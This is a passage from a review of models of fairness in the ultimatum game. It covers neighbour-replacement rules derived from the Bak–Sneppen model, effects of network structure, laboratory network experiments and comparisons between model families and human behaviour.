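This is possible because the players keep meeting. A responder who rejects an offer of 0.3 loses 0.3 now, but gains 0.2 in every later round if the proposer moves up to half. Players in this model value each round at 90% of the one before it, so the later gains are worth up to 1.8 in total. Because the proposer learns to offer more, the responder gains more than it loses by rejecting, so the rejection is not altruistic in the strict sense.

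Zhang and colleagues then gave players an additional reward when both earned the same. With a moderate weight on this reward, proposers always offered half, but most responders lowered their threshold to 0.3. Responders could safely accept a rare low offer because the reward gave proposers another reason to be fair. Offers became fairer while the willingness to punish declined, so higher offers can be a misleading measure of punishment.

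According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), learning alone also produces fairness when players alternate roles or receive them at random, and when they interact only with their neighbors on a line. These findings challenge the idea that fairness requires a particular network. They also don't support Sinatra and colleagues' explanation, because these players reach high thresholds in a different way.

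Network structure can still make some difference when players learn from their own results. In *Evolutionary ultimatum game on complex networks under incomplete information*, players don't know one another's strategies. Fairness emerged from every starting distribution, but at a lower level than with full information. The number of neighbours had little effect, though small-world networks, which are mostly local with a few long-range links, had different effects from scale-free networks. The strong influence of the number of neighbours in the copying models may therefore come partly from copying itself, since players who learn from their own results don't need to outdo their neighbours.

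## When the poorest player is replaced together with its neighbours

When players copy whoever earns more, a player gains by ending up ahead of its neighbours. Sinatra and colleagues also tried a rule that makes it dangerous to leave a neighbour poor. After each round, the player with the lowest total payoff in the population is removed together with all its neighbours, however rich they are. Newcomers with random strategies take over their places and contacts, and all payoffs return to zero. Successful strategies can survive under this rule, but they don't spread because players never copy each other.

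Suppose a player offers a neighbour 0.1, the neighbour offers 0.5 in return, and both accept. The player earns 1.4 from the meeting and the neighbour 0.6. Under a copying rule, the neighbour might adopt the low offer, but under the replacement rule, the player is replaced too if the neighbour ends up poorest. Had the player offered 0.4, the payoffs would have been 1.1 and 0.9. The player would then be closer to being the poorest, but less likely to be replaced because of the neighbour.

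The rule comes from a model of evolution by the physicists Per Bak and Kim Sneppen. Paczuski and Bak describe the model in *Self-Organization of Complex Systems*. Species sit on a circle, each with a random fitness between 0 and 1. At every step, the least fit species goes extinct and a new one with a random fitness takes its place. Its two neighbours also get new random values, because their surroundings have changed. Eventually most species have a fitness above about 0.67.

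### A penalty that no player chooses

Sinatra and colleagues call the rule "social penalty", but it differs from rejecting an offer. A responder who rejects an offer chooses to give up their share, and harms only the proposer who made it. The rule automatically replaces every neighbour of the poorest player, including those who were generous.

Rejection is also risky under this rule because it lowers both players' payoffs, and if either becomes the poorest, both are replaced. In a small group where players copy each other, rejection can help the responder because the proposer loses more. Here, as long as everyone else's strategy stays the same, accepting an offer never increases the responder's risk of being replaced. High thresholds can still persist, because newcomers have an average threshold of one half and each round replaces only one neighbourhood.

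### Where high thresholds disappear

In *Critical Behavior in an Evolutionary Ultimatum Game with Social Structure*, Eguíluz and Tessone (2009) applied the rule to players whose offer equals their threshold (*p* = *q*). On a ring where each player has two neighbours, values above 0.56 disappeared.

A short calculation accounts for this figure. The player with the highest *p* on the ring has both its offers accepted but rejects both its neighbours' offers, so it earns 2(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.56 this is 0.88, compared with a population average of 1. Eguíluz and Tessone give the lowest surviving payoff as 1.76, exactly twice as much, so they seem to have counted each meeting twice, which doesn't change who is poorest.

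Players with low values can survive if their neighbours are generous. A player who accepts any offer earns 1 if both neighbours offer half, but only 0.7 if one offers 0.2 and the other 0.5. Many low-value players therefore disappear too, and the most common values are just below the cutoff.

On a random network where everyone had the same number of neighbours, the cutoff was 0.88. The player with the highest value earns only 0.12 per neighbour, compared with 0.44 on the ring. The higher cutoff therefore indicates weaker selection, since much poorer players survive. Selection is also weaker on random networks in the original model. Moreno and Vazquez, in *The Bak-Sneppen Model on Scale-Free Networks*, cite a lowest stable fitness of about 0.34 for random networks with an average of two neighbours, roughly half the level on the ring. Replacements on a ring keep hitting the same small area,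 while on a random network they probably disturb more players who were doing well.

Eguíluz and Tessone found no cutoff on scale-free networks with an average of four neighbours. Values from 0 to 1 all survived, with a peak near 0.5, although those close to 1 were rare. The highest values belonged mainly to hubs. The lowest surviving payoff was about the same as on the ring, or 0.875 if each meeting counts once. A player with *k* neighbours who all have lower values earns *k*(1 − *p*), and can therefore survive if

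*p* ≤ 1 − 0.875/*k*.

This limit is 0.56 with two neighbours, 0.91 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred.

Dividing each payoff by the player's degree removes this advantage, as it would under copying. Eguíluz and Tessone report that a cutoff then returns, but moves towards 1 as the network grows. Moreno and Vazquez's results suggest why. In the original model on scale-free networks, the lowest stable fitness falls towards zero as the number of species grows, reaching 0.044 with 100,000 species, because replacing a hub disturbs a large part of the network. If the lowest surviving payoff per neighbour falls in the same way in the ultimatum game, players with values close to 1 can survive again.

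### Avalanches of replacements

Eguíluz and Tessone also present their model as a case of self-organised criticality. *Models of Extinction* explains the idea with a growing pile of sand. Each added grain may start an avalanche, and avalanches get larger as the pile steepens. Once the slope is steep enough for an avalanche of any size, the sliding sand keeps it from getting steeper. The pile therefore reaches this critical slope without anyone adjusting it.

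A newcomer with a bad strategy may make itself or a neighbour the next poorest player, so one replacement can lead to an avalanche of others nearby. Eguíluz and Tessone found that the lengths of these avalanches follow a power law. On the ring, avalanches ten times as long were ten times as rare, or about 32 times as rare after 15% of the links were rewired. Scale-free networks also produced a power law.

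These patterns come from the replacement rule and reveal little about bargaining. On the ring, the exponents match those of the Bak–Sneppen model, which contains no game. Jeong and Park (2010), in *Emergence of Cooperation with Self-organized Criticality*, used the same rule with the prisoner's dilemma and found an exponent of 3.17 for the distance between successive poorest players, compared with 3.16 in the ultimatum game. A power law is also weak evidence that a real society works this way, because many power laws have other explanations, as Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015) point out in *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*.

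### Three settings on two kinds of network

Sinatra and colleagues ran the replacement rule for up to ten million rounds on the same networks and in the same three settings as their copying rule.

| Setting | Random network | Scale-free network |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = *q* | Offers spread almost evenly, fewer at the extremes | Peak near 0.75; hubs offer less than 0.2 |
| *p* = 1 − *q* | Offers spread almost evenly, average 0.5 | Peaks near 0.3 and 1, average 0.5; hubs offer nearly everything |
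| Independent | Players split between low offers with high thresholds and the reverse | Offers peak near 0.4 and thresholds near 0.6 |

With *p* = *q*, hubs exploit their poorly connected neighbours. A player who offers 0.75 to two hubs that offer 0.2 earns 0.25 from each, or 0.5 in total. A hub with 40 such neighbours earns 30.

This contradicts Eguíluz and Tessone, who found the highest values at the hubs. Both teams used scale-free networks of 10,000 players with an average of four neighbours, so network size cannot explain the difference. Sinatra and colleagues ran their model for longer, but Eguíluz and Tessone also describe their distribution as settled. Eguíluz and Tessone's pattern is easier to explain from the payoffs. If two hubs offer 0.9, a neighbour with any lower value earns 1.8 from them and is unlikely to be the poorest. Sinatra and colleagues expected the rule to make hubs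 generous, and they acknowledge that their selfish hubs contradict this. Someone would have to rerun the model to settle the matter.

### Why a hub can give everything away

The expected generosity does appear with pragmatic players, for whom *p* = 1 − *q*. A hub that offers the whole sum keeps nothing as proposer, but its *q* is 0, so it accepts whatever its neighbours offer. If it has *k* neighbours and their average offer is *p̄*, it earns *kp̄*.

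To survive, the hub only has to avoid being the poorest player or the neighbour of the poorest. The least connected players have two neighbours and can earn at most 2 from each, so the lowest payoff in the population cannot exceed 4. A hub is therefore never the poorest if

*p̄* > 4/*k*.

With 40 neighbours, an average offer above 0.1 is enough. If the neighbours offer 0.3, the lower of the two peaks, the hub earns 12 and each neighbour earns 1.7 from the hub alone.

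Generosity also reduces the second danger, which is being replaced because a neighbour is the poorest player. A hub with 100 neighbours faces this risk from every one of them, compared with only two for a player with two neighbours. The hub has income to spare, and sharing it helps keep its neighbours out of last place. Sinatra and colleagues call the hubs' behaviour truly altruistic, but by this argument generosity helps the hub itself survive.

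The most generous players in this setting are also the least willing to punish. A hub that offers the whole sum accepts any offer, while a poorly connected player who offers 0.3 rejects anything below 0.7.

### Independent offers and thresholds

When offers and thresholds can vary separately, many players on both networks still end up close to *p* = 1 − *q*. On the random network, offers below 0.25 and thresholds above 0.75 become especially common. A smaller group makes high offers and accepts low ones.

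On the scale-free network, the population first moves towards low offers and high thresholds, so few deals go through. It later settles at the peaks of 0.4 and 0.6, which mostly represent poorly connected players. Players with intermediate to high degrees offer about 0.5 on average and accept about 0.2. As degree increases, offers generally rise and thresholds fall.

Hubs' generosity can explain why their neighbours succeed with low offers, but not why those neighbours have high thresholds. A player who offers 0.2 and demands 0.8 does well next to one who offers 0.8 and accepts 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, it would earn just as much from that neighbour and more from anyone who offered 0.5. Random newcomers keep high thresholds in the population, but their thresholds average only 0.5, so they don't explain a peak at 0.6 or an excess above 0.75. Sinatra and colleagues give no reason why selection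 would favour such demands. Two neighbours who both have the typical offer of 0.4 and the typical threshold of 0.6 reject each other's offers and earn nothing from their meeting.

Under this rule, clustering mainly affects thresholds, rather than offers as it did under copying. When clustering increased on scale-free networks, offers stayed about the same, but the distribution of thresholds shifted to peak at very high values.

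### Independence from topology depends on the rule

According to *A Self-organized model for network evolution* (2008), the original Bak–Sneppen model gives a step-shaped distribution of fitness on every fixed network studied, and only the position of the step varies. In the ultimatum game, the network also changes the shape of the distribution. Pragmatic players make almost every offer about equally often on a random network but split into two groups on a scale-free one. With independent thresholds, the split appears on the random network instead, and the distribution on the scale-free network has a single peak.

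Sinatra and colleagues claim independence from topology only under natural selection, their name for the copying rule, and their own results show why this limit is necessary. Such a claim can hold for at most one update rule at a time. Even "copying" is too broad a category, since thresholds fell almost to zero on a square lattice when players copied their best-paid neighbour with small errors.

### Does the rule describe anything real?

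The biological reasons for replacing the neighbours do not carry over well to the game. In the original model, a change in one species alters its neighbours' chances of survival. *Self-Organization and Complex Networks* (2008) gives the example of predator and prey. The effect may be good or bad, so the neighbours' fitness is redrawn at random. In the ultimatum game, a newcomer already changes its neighbours' payoffs by making and accepting different offers, so replacing their strategies as well needs a separate justification.

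Removing only the lowest earner is also harder to defend here. *Models of Extinction* explains that Bak and Sneppen assumed the time a species needs to evolve rises exponentially with the size of the barrier it must cross, so the species with the lowest barrier almost always changes first. Nothing similar applies to payoffs, so someone who earns slightly more than the poorest player should be nearly as likely to be replaced.

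Jeong and Park think a more feasible interpretation is chain bankruptcy, in which one firm's failure brings down its partners. They replace each neighbour of the poorest player with probability ω. On a ring, the poorest player is at first typically a cooperator between two defectors. Replacing that cooperator with a random player reduces the number of cooperators by half on average, and replacing a defector increases it by half, so the expected change is ω − 1/2. When ω was 0.2, cooperation fell at first but later rose above its starting level, because the surviving cooperators were in groups and defectors next to other defectors became the poorest. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can therefore increase even when the neighbours aren't certain to be replaced. Neither ultimatum game study varied this probability.

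The bankruptcy analogy fits hubs poorly, however. A firm with a hundred customers can usually survive losing one, but the rule replaces a hub whenever any of its neighbours is the poorest player. A more realistic rule would make a player's risk of being replaced depend on how much of its income came from the partner who failed.

Thresholds can also rise when the poorest player is replaced alone. *Altruism may arise from individual selection*, by Sánchez and Cuesta, describes a model in which random pairs divide 100 units and a near-copy of the richest player periodically replaces the poorest. With *p* = *q*, 1,000 players, a starting threshold of 1 for everyone and 10,000 games between replacements, thresholds usually settled between 40 and 50. Sánchez and Cuesta attribute the rise to chance differences in how often players play. When offers and thresholds were independent, the population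 never settled.

To use the rule as a social sanction, a community must be able to identify its poorest member and remove everyone who dealt with that person. Sinatra and colleagues admit that this is "undiscriminating (and likely unfair)". The enforcers also give up no payoff, unlike a player who rejects a low offer.

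## How the models compare with human behaviour

In most of the network models, every player both proposes and responds, and in many, each player also keeps the same few neighbours in every round. In 2018, Han and colleagues designed an experiment around these two assumptions, with 321 students at Beijing Normal University. Nine groups played on a virtual ring, where each student had the same four neighbours throughout. In two comparison groups, a computer drew four new partners for each student every round.

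In each round, students chose one offer and one acceptance threshold between 0 and 100 points. Both applied to all four partners, and everyone took both roles with each partner. Students then saw what their partners had chosen and earned. The games lasted up to 70 rounds.

| | Fixed neighbours, all rounds | Fixed neighbours, rounds 36–70 | Changing partners, all rounds | Changing partners, rounds 36–70 |
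|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean offer | 22.8 | 19.2 | 17.8 | 13.0 |
| Mean threshold | 10.5 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.5 |

Offers began at about 50 in both kinds of group and fell in both, but faster when partners changed. Thresholds began at about 10, stayed there among fixed neighbours and dropped to about 5 among changing partners. In the first round, about half of the students already had a threshold of 0 or 1, so they would accept almost any offer. The most popular strategies were to offer 10 or 20 and demand nothing.

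The students would have earned an average of 100 points if responders had accepted every offer. They averaged 90.5 with fixed neighbours and 92.1 with changing partners, so responders rejected roughly 9.5% and 8% of offers, respectively.

Wedgwood's simulations used the same kind of ring, with four neighbours per player, and ended with an average offer of 0.29 and an average threshold of 0.27. The students' averages over all rounds were 0.23 and 0.10. The model roughly matches the students' offers and correctly predicts that fixed neighbours raise them, but its threshold is more than twice the students'.

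The experiment also gives little support to the idea that people come to demand about as much as they offer, which Iranzo and colleagues had predicted for players with few partners and randomly changing roles. In 76% of the choices made by students with fixed neighbours, the offer was higher than the threshold. This is not an exact test of the prediction, because the students played both roles in every round.

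### How proposers responded to their neighbours

Proposers gradually learned to make the offers that would have earned them the most against their partners' previous thresholds. Few made these best responses at first, but about half did by the end. Many others offered one to five points more, perhaps as a margin of safety.

The best response always equals one of the partners' thresholds. Suppose three neighbours accept anything and the fourth demands 20. A proposer who offers nothing keeps 100 points with three of them and gets nothing from the fourth, an average of 75. All four accept an offer of 20, which earns the proposer 80, so one demanding neighbour raises the offer to everybody. If the fourth neighbour demands 30, meeting the demand would earn only 70, so the proposer does better to offer nothing. With four neighbours, a single responder can enforce a demand of up to 25 in this way.

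When partners change every round, a proposer has to respond to the whole group. If only one responder in ten demands 20, offering nothing earns 90 on average and offering 20 earns 80, so no proposer has a reason to meet the demand. In a fixed network, that responder's four neighbours might have a reason to meet it. This could explain why offers fell further when partners changed.

The share of students who would accept almost any offer declined over time among those with fixed neighbours but stayed constant among those with changing partners. Han and colleagues suggest that some students raised their thresholds to the lowest offer their neighbours were making. They lose no money by doing this as long as their neighbours keep making the same offers. A threshold of 10 among neighbours who all offer 20 is therefore little evidence of a willingness to lose money by rejecting an offer.

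Less time to think may have made proposers more generous. Offers were higher and best responses less common in the two groups limited to 30 seconds per decision than in those allowed 45. But the reported correlation of 0.95 between decision time and best responses comes from only four categories of groups.

### When each person keeps one role

The same team had already studied people who were always proposers or always responders. Han, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of communities and diversity in social networks*, divided 200 people into four groups of 25 proposers and 25 responders. One group played on a regular network in which everyone had four neighbours, and another on a random network in which everyone had two to six. Two comparison groups had the same numbers of contacts, but their partners changed every round. The table gives averages over 60 rounds, again out of 100 points.

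| Group | Mean offer | Spread of offers (standard deviation) | Mean threshold | Spread of thresholds (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular network | 44.9 | 5.9 | 36.4 | 12.7 |
| Changing partners, comparison for the regular network | 40.3 | 1.6 | 31.7 | 7.6 |
| Random network | 38.9 | 8.3 | 32.8 | 9.9 |
| Changing partners, comparison for the random network | 40.7 | 2.3 | 31.5 | 7.9 |

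In the last 30 rounds, offers averaged 43.3 and thresholds 35.8 on the fixed networks, compared with 41.8 and 33.7 with changing partners. Responders were therefore willing to reject low offers whether or not they had fixed neighbours. Their thresholds were somewhat higher than the average of 0.271 from other experiments.

Fixed networks had a much clearer effect on the variety of offers. Proposers who shared many of the same responders began making similar offers, and neighbouring clusters settled at different levels. In one case, a responder with a low threshold raised it and rejected offers from all four neighbours in round 29. By round 33, all four were offering enough to be accepted. When partners changed every round, proposers faced much the same mix of responders and settled on similar offers.

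To check whether an unusual set of responders had produced the clusters, the researchers swapped the recorded thresholds between the fixed and changing groups and recalculated the best offers. The best offers still varied more on the fixed networks. The researchers also simulated scale-free networks, using best-responding proposers and thresholds from the experiment. With 1,000 players and an average of four contacts, the mean offer was 41.0 with fixed links and 40.9 with changing ones, but the standard deviations were 5.8 and 2.2. These simulations cannot show how a scale-free network would affect thresholds, because the thresholds came from people on other networks.

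Proposers also responded to information about thresholds, as they do in models of reputation and commitment. The screen listed the previous round's choices in descending order, so proposers knew what their neighbours had demanded as a group, but not which neighbour had set which threshold. Proposers and responders never swapped roles, so a proposer could not copy a neighbour's threshold, and the clusters must have formed differently from those in the copying models.

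### Demanding responders with many contacts

Later experiments from overlapping teams examined whether hubs matter. In *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) first had people play 30 rounds with changing partners. In each group, the researchers called the six of 24 responders with the highest thresholds "leaders". Everyone then played another 30 rounds on a fixed network.

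In one version, all responders had four neighbours. In two others, six responders had seven neighbours and 18 had three. The leaders held well-connected positions in one of these and poorly connected positions in the other. Offers and thresholds were highest when the leaders had seven neighbours, with offers averaging 47.9 over the last ten rounds.

The researchers explain this with a simple model in which proposers offer either 40 or 20 and only leaders reject 20. If a share *w* of a proposer's meetings are with leaders, the proposer earns 60 by offering 40 and an average of 80(1 − *w*) by offering 20. Offering 40 earns more when *w* is above 1/4.

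| Position of the six leaders | Share of meetings with leaders (*w*) | Average payoff from offering 20 | Average payoff from offering 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three neighbours each | 3/16 | 65 | 60 |
| Four neighbours each | 4/16 | 60 | 60 |
| Seven neighbours each | 7/16 | 45 | 60 |

The model correctly predicts that offers are highest when leaders are well connected. But it predicts that offers are lowest when leaders have three neighbours, whereas offers and thresholds in the experiment were lowest on the regular network. The leaders' position is therefore only part of the explanation.

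Another test used a fixed network in both stages. Average offers in the last ten rounds rose from 46.9 on the regular network to 49.5 after the leaders moved to well-connected positions, and average thresholds rose from 35.9 to 41.5. Since the second network always came after the first, some of this rise could be due to experience.

Leaders earned less than other responders in the first stage, when partners kept changing, but more once they had fixed neighbours who learned to meet their demands. Their rejections in the fixed network may therefore have been an investment in better offers later. Only their behaviour in the first stage, when they kept rejecting offers even though this left them worse off, comes close to altruistic punishment in the strict sense.

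However, high thresholds do not require hubs. In *Data-driven evolutionary game models for the spread of fairness and cooperation*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) analysed a network of nine proposers and nine responders from an experiment on the hormone oxytocin. In the placebo group, responders with six neighbours demanded 43% on average and those with three demanded 47%.

The hubs in these experiments also differ from those in the model of Sinatra and colleagues. In that model, hubs add up their earnings from all their neighbours and become rich, so others copy them. In the experiments, scores were averages per contact, and well-connected responders influenced others by rejecting offers from more proposers. Simulations in the 2025 study suggest that this influence depends on how demanding the hubs are. On scale-free networks with 10,000 players and an average of four contacts, the mean offer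 was 43.8 when the most demanding responders were hubs, 40.5 when positions were random and 33.6 when the most lenient were hubs.

### Why people rejected less when they played both roles

In the later rounds of the two experiments, thresholds on fixed networks averaged 35.8 when people played one role and 9.9 when they played both. Fewer than 4% of responders in the single-role groups would accept almost any offer, compared with 38% of people who played both roles with fixed neighbours. These results fit poorly with the copying models, in which a player who rejects a low offer can end up ahead only because they play both roles.

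Suppose two people each offer the other 10 of 100 points. If both accept, both finish with 100. If one rejects, that person still keeps 90 as proposer, while the other has only the 10 points they accepted. A person who dislikes unequal outcomes therefore has a reason to accept, because rejecting would create inequality. If each person has only one role, the same dislike is a reason to reject, because accepting leaves the proposer with 90 and the responder with 10, while rejecting leaves both with nothing.

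Han and colleagues likewise suggest that equal status may prevent the anger or dislike of inequality that leads people to reject low offers. Their other, more practical explanation is that someone who is always a responder can earn more only by demanding more, whereas someone who plays both roles can also lower their own offers. People may find lowering offers the more obvious way to raise their income, because making an offer feels active and setting a threshold feels passive. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

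The comparison does not prove that playing both roles caused the whole difference. The researchers compared two separate experiments, and only the later one showed people their partners' scores. They also treated each person as a separate observation when testing the difference, although people in the same group influenced one another. The difference is too large to be explained by that statistical error, but earlier one-shot experiments disagree about the effect of playing both roles. Two found that proposers kept more for themselves, and one found that they kept less.

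The researchers attribute the models' failure mainly to the assumption that players imitate each other. Students could see what their partners earned and could have copied the most successful one, but most tried to improve their own payoffs through best responses or trial and error. Rejecting an offer can put a player ahead of a neighbour without raising the player's own payoff, so a high threshold can spread by imitation even if it doesn't appeal to someone who wants more points. A simulation with trial-and-error learning reproduced the fall in offers, but it took the thresholds from the students' choices and so could not explain them.

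The results from seventy laboratory rounds count against the idea that people with fixed neighbours come to reject more offers because they copy whoever earns more. They cannot rule out the broader idea that a readiness to reject low offers evolved over many generations.

### Groups, resources and the time between births

Schank and Miller tried to explain such an inherited disposition with their group model, inspired by hunter-gatherers. Each round, group members pair up at random to divide a sum that varies from round to round, and one member of each pair is randomly chosen as the proposer. Offers and thresholds range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

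When a group splits, each member has an even chance of leaving, and nine times out of ten the new group settles next to the old one. One child in ten joins a neighbouring group at birth.

Let *m* be the minimum number of rounds between births and μ the average sum at stake. To have a child, a player must meet two conditions:

- at least *m* rounds have passed since the player's own birth or last attempt to have a child
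- the player has saved at least θ = *m*μ/2.

The amount θ equals the average income over *m* rounds when everyone accepts. The player pays it after each attempt to reproduce, and the child survives only if the population is below its limit, usually 10,000. In the versions without a minimum interval, players need only the savings to reproduce. If people bargain about once a week, 150 rounds take about three years, close to the average time between births in human populations without birth control.

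### How the interval favours generosity

The interval limits what a player can gain from low offers. In a group of ten with an average sum of 1 and an interval of 150 rounds, for example, a child requires 75 units. If nine members offer 0.4, one offers 0.1, and everyone accepts, the player who offers 0.1 earns 0.65 per round on average and the others about 0.48.

| | Stingy player | Each of the others |
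|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed to save 75 units | 115 | 155 |
| Rounds between births without a minimum interval | 115 | 155 |
| Rounds between births with a minimum of 150 | 150 | 155 |

Without the interval, the stingy player can have children about 34% more often than the others, but with it the advantage falls to about 3%. But if fewer than six of the nine others accept the low offer, the stingy player earns less than 0.5 per round and has to wait longer than 150 rounds. A player who makes a generous offer therefore gives up little and is protected against rejection.

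Avoiding rejections matters more in groups, because members who lose income have fewer children and their group splits less often. Schank and Miller greatly exaggerate this loss when they say that one member who rejects everyone's offers in a group of ten would leave the other nine with a tenth or less of their normal income. Each of the nine meets the demanding member once in nine rounds on average and proposes in half of those meetings. At an offer of 0.4, they lose about 7% of their income and need 161 rounds instead of 150 to save enough for a child. The demanding member loses 40% and needs 250 rounds.

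A longer interval also makes each game less important. On average, one round brings in 4% of what a child requires when the interval is 25 rounds, but only 0.2% when it is 500. A single generous offer or rejection is therefore a smaller loss. Rejections are a large loss by comparison because the benefits of stinginess are capped.

This argument explains why offers are high and thresholds are lower, but not why responders would reject anything. If nearly everyone offers 0.4, any threshold from 0 to 0.4 works equally well, and random mutation could keep the average near 0.2. Rejection might also hold back rivals within a group, but groups with a maximum size of 20 had only about nine members on average, so by the 1/*N* rule responders would benefit only from rejecting offers below 0.11. Much of the average threshold may therefore come from mutation and weak selection among thresholds that nobody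 tests.

### What evolved with and without groups and intervals

Schank and Miller ran each version ten times for 1,000 generations and measured behaviour over the last 100. The table gives approximate results for populations that began with random strategies.

| Population | Minimum interval | Mean offer | Mean threshold | Gap | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | with or without | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 3–5% |
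| Groups | without | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.06–0.09 | – |
| Groups | with | 0.40 or more | 0.2–0.3 | 0.16–0.20 | usually below 16% |
| Human subjects | | 0.415 | 0.271 | 0.144 | 16% |

Groups with a maximum size of 20 and an interval of 150 rounds came close to the human figures. The average offer, average threshold and gap were all slightly too high, and the rejection rate was slightly too low. The chance of rejection also fell fairly steadily as offers rose, to 2.5% for offers of half or more, compared with about 4% in experiments. The distributions of offers and thresholds also resembled the human ones. Matching distributions is harder than matching averages, and many earlier models fail to do it.

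The rejection rate should be interpreted with some caution, however. The researchers measured it by randomly pairing 1,000 players from the whole population, so most pairs came from different groups and would never have bargained with each other in the simulation. This resembles an experiment with strangers, but the rate includes rejections between groups with different habits as well as rejections within groups. When the researchers tripled the population while keeping the maximum group size at 60, rejections rose by 43%, although average offers and thresholds changed by only 2%. They had expected more rejections because a larger population contains more groups and so more variation between them. In people, by contrast, much of the variation is between individuals in the same population.

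### Mutation, group size and resources

In most simulations, each child's offer and threshold had a 1% chance of mutating. Raising this to 10% lowered offers in the groups, especially large ones, and narrowed the gap. Average thresholds stayed slightly above 0.2. In well-mixed populations, the same change raised offers by about 0.07, so frequent mutation brought the two kinds of population closer together. At 0.1%, offers in the groups were slightly higher than at 1% for intervals of up to 200 rounds, but rejections were generally fewer.

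High offers evolved in groups with maximum sizes from 20 to 100 when strategies were random at the start. When everyone began by offering and demanding nothing, several populations with the largest groups seemed to settle at offers of around 0.3, and one at 0.2. Rejections became rarer as groups grew or intervals lengthened. Whether children had one parent or two made no difference, and offers stayed high even when half of all children tried to move to another group. Kinship within groups is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of high offers.

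The results depend more on the savings required to have a child. Changing this amount by 1% had little effect. But with intervals of at least 200 rounds, raising it by 8% to 10% lowered offers and thresholds almost to their levels without intervals, because players who saved faster could again have children sooner. Lowering it also mattered, because players could then reject some offers and still save enough. With a maximum group size of 100 and intervals of 300 rounds or more, a reduction of 4% or more often brought offers down to the levels of well-mixed populations. In the smallest groups, it could instead raise offers, in one case to an average of 0.87.

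Offers were much less sensitive to the cost of a child when intervals lasted only 25 or 50 rounds. With longer intervals, the main result requires that cost to be almost exactly what an average player earns during the interval. Schank and Miller reply that the interval should evolve to match the available resources. That is plausible, but they fixed the interval in their simulations, so they have not shown that it would evolve to match closely enough.

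In small groups, offers also depended on how the model treated the player left without a partner when a group had an odd number of members. This player bargained with someone who had already played, and who kept nothing from the extra game. Other rules gave substantially different offers when the maximum group size was 20, but similar ones in larger groups.

### Comparing the families of models

Debove, Baumard and André (2016), in *Models of the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game*, reviewed 36 models and sorted them into six families: alternating roles, reputation, noise, spite, spatial structure and empathy. They compared five of the main models in simulations and concluded that inconsistent terms and concepts were slowing progress in the field. Schank and Miller add a seventh family, based on kinship, and place their own model under both noise and spatial structure.

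The table compares an example from each of five model families with human subjects. The figures come from the simulations and calculations described earlier, and a dash marks a pattern with no comparable figure.

| Model | Mean offer | Mean threshold | Gap | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human subjects | 0.415 | 0.271 | 0.144 | 16% |
| Reputation, with plenty of information | near 0.5 | slightly lower | small | – |
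| Noise, at selected intensities | 0.3–0.5 | 0.2–0.35 | similar to people | – |
| Spite, with two possible offers | 0.28 | – | – | about 25% |
| Empathy | near 0.5 | near 0.5 | none | about 50% |
| Square lattice, 1,600 players, most copying rules | 0.34–0.41 | 0.33–0.38 | 0.01–0.04 | nearly 50% |
| Groups with birth intervals | 0.40 or more | 0.2–0.3 | 0.16–0.20 | usually below 16% |

Most of the model families can produce mean offers between 0.3 and 0.5, so mean offers do little to distinguish them. The gap between what players offer and what they demand is more informative. Empathy models set the two equal by definition, and players on the lattice demand almost as much as they offer, so both predict far too many rejections when players' strategies differ slightly. Spite models also predict too many rejections, and their mixture of players who offer a tenth and players who offer half leaves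 out the moderate offers that people often make.

Akdeniz and van Veelen showed that noise can reproduce the averages and the gap but not the underlying distributions. Schank and Miller's model has the same weakness at a mutation rate of 10%.

Reputation has the best support from the network experiments, because proposers raised their offers when they learned that their neighbours were demanding. In the simulations, strong reputation effects push thresholds too close to offers, while weaker ones leave room for intermediate values. The theory also has to explain why responders who expect no later benefit still reject low offers, as the leaders did while their partners were changing.

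The remaining two families are harder to judge on these four patterns. In models with alternating roles, such as the economist Ariel Rubinstein's, a rejection leads to another offer instead of destroying the sum, so it is not the same kind of punishment. One kinship model, by Hintze and Hertwig, added kin recognition to the noise model of Rand and colleagues, and generous offers then evolved without extremely weak selection. This helps explain generous offers, but people also reject low offers from anonymous strangers, whom they have no reason to take for relatives.
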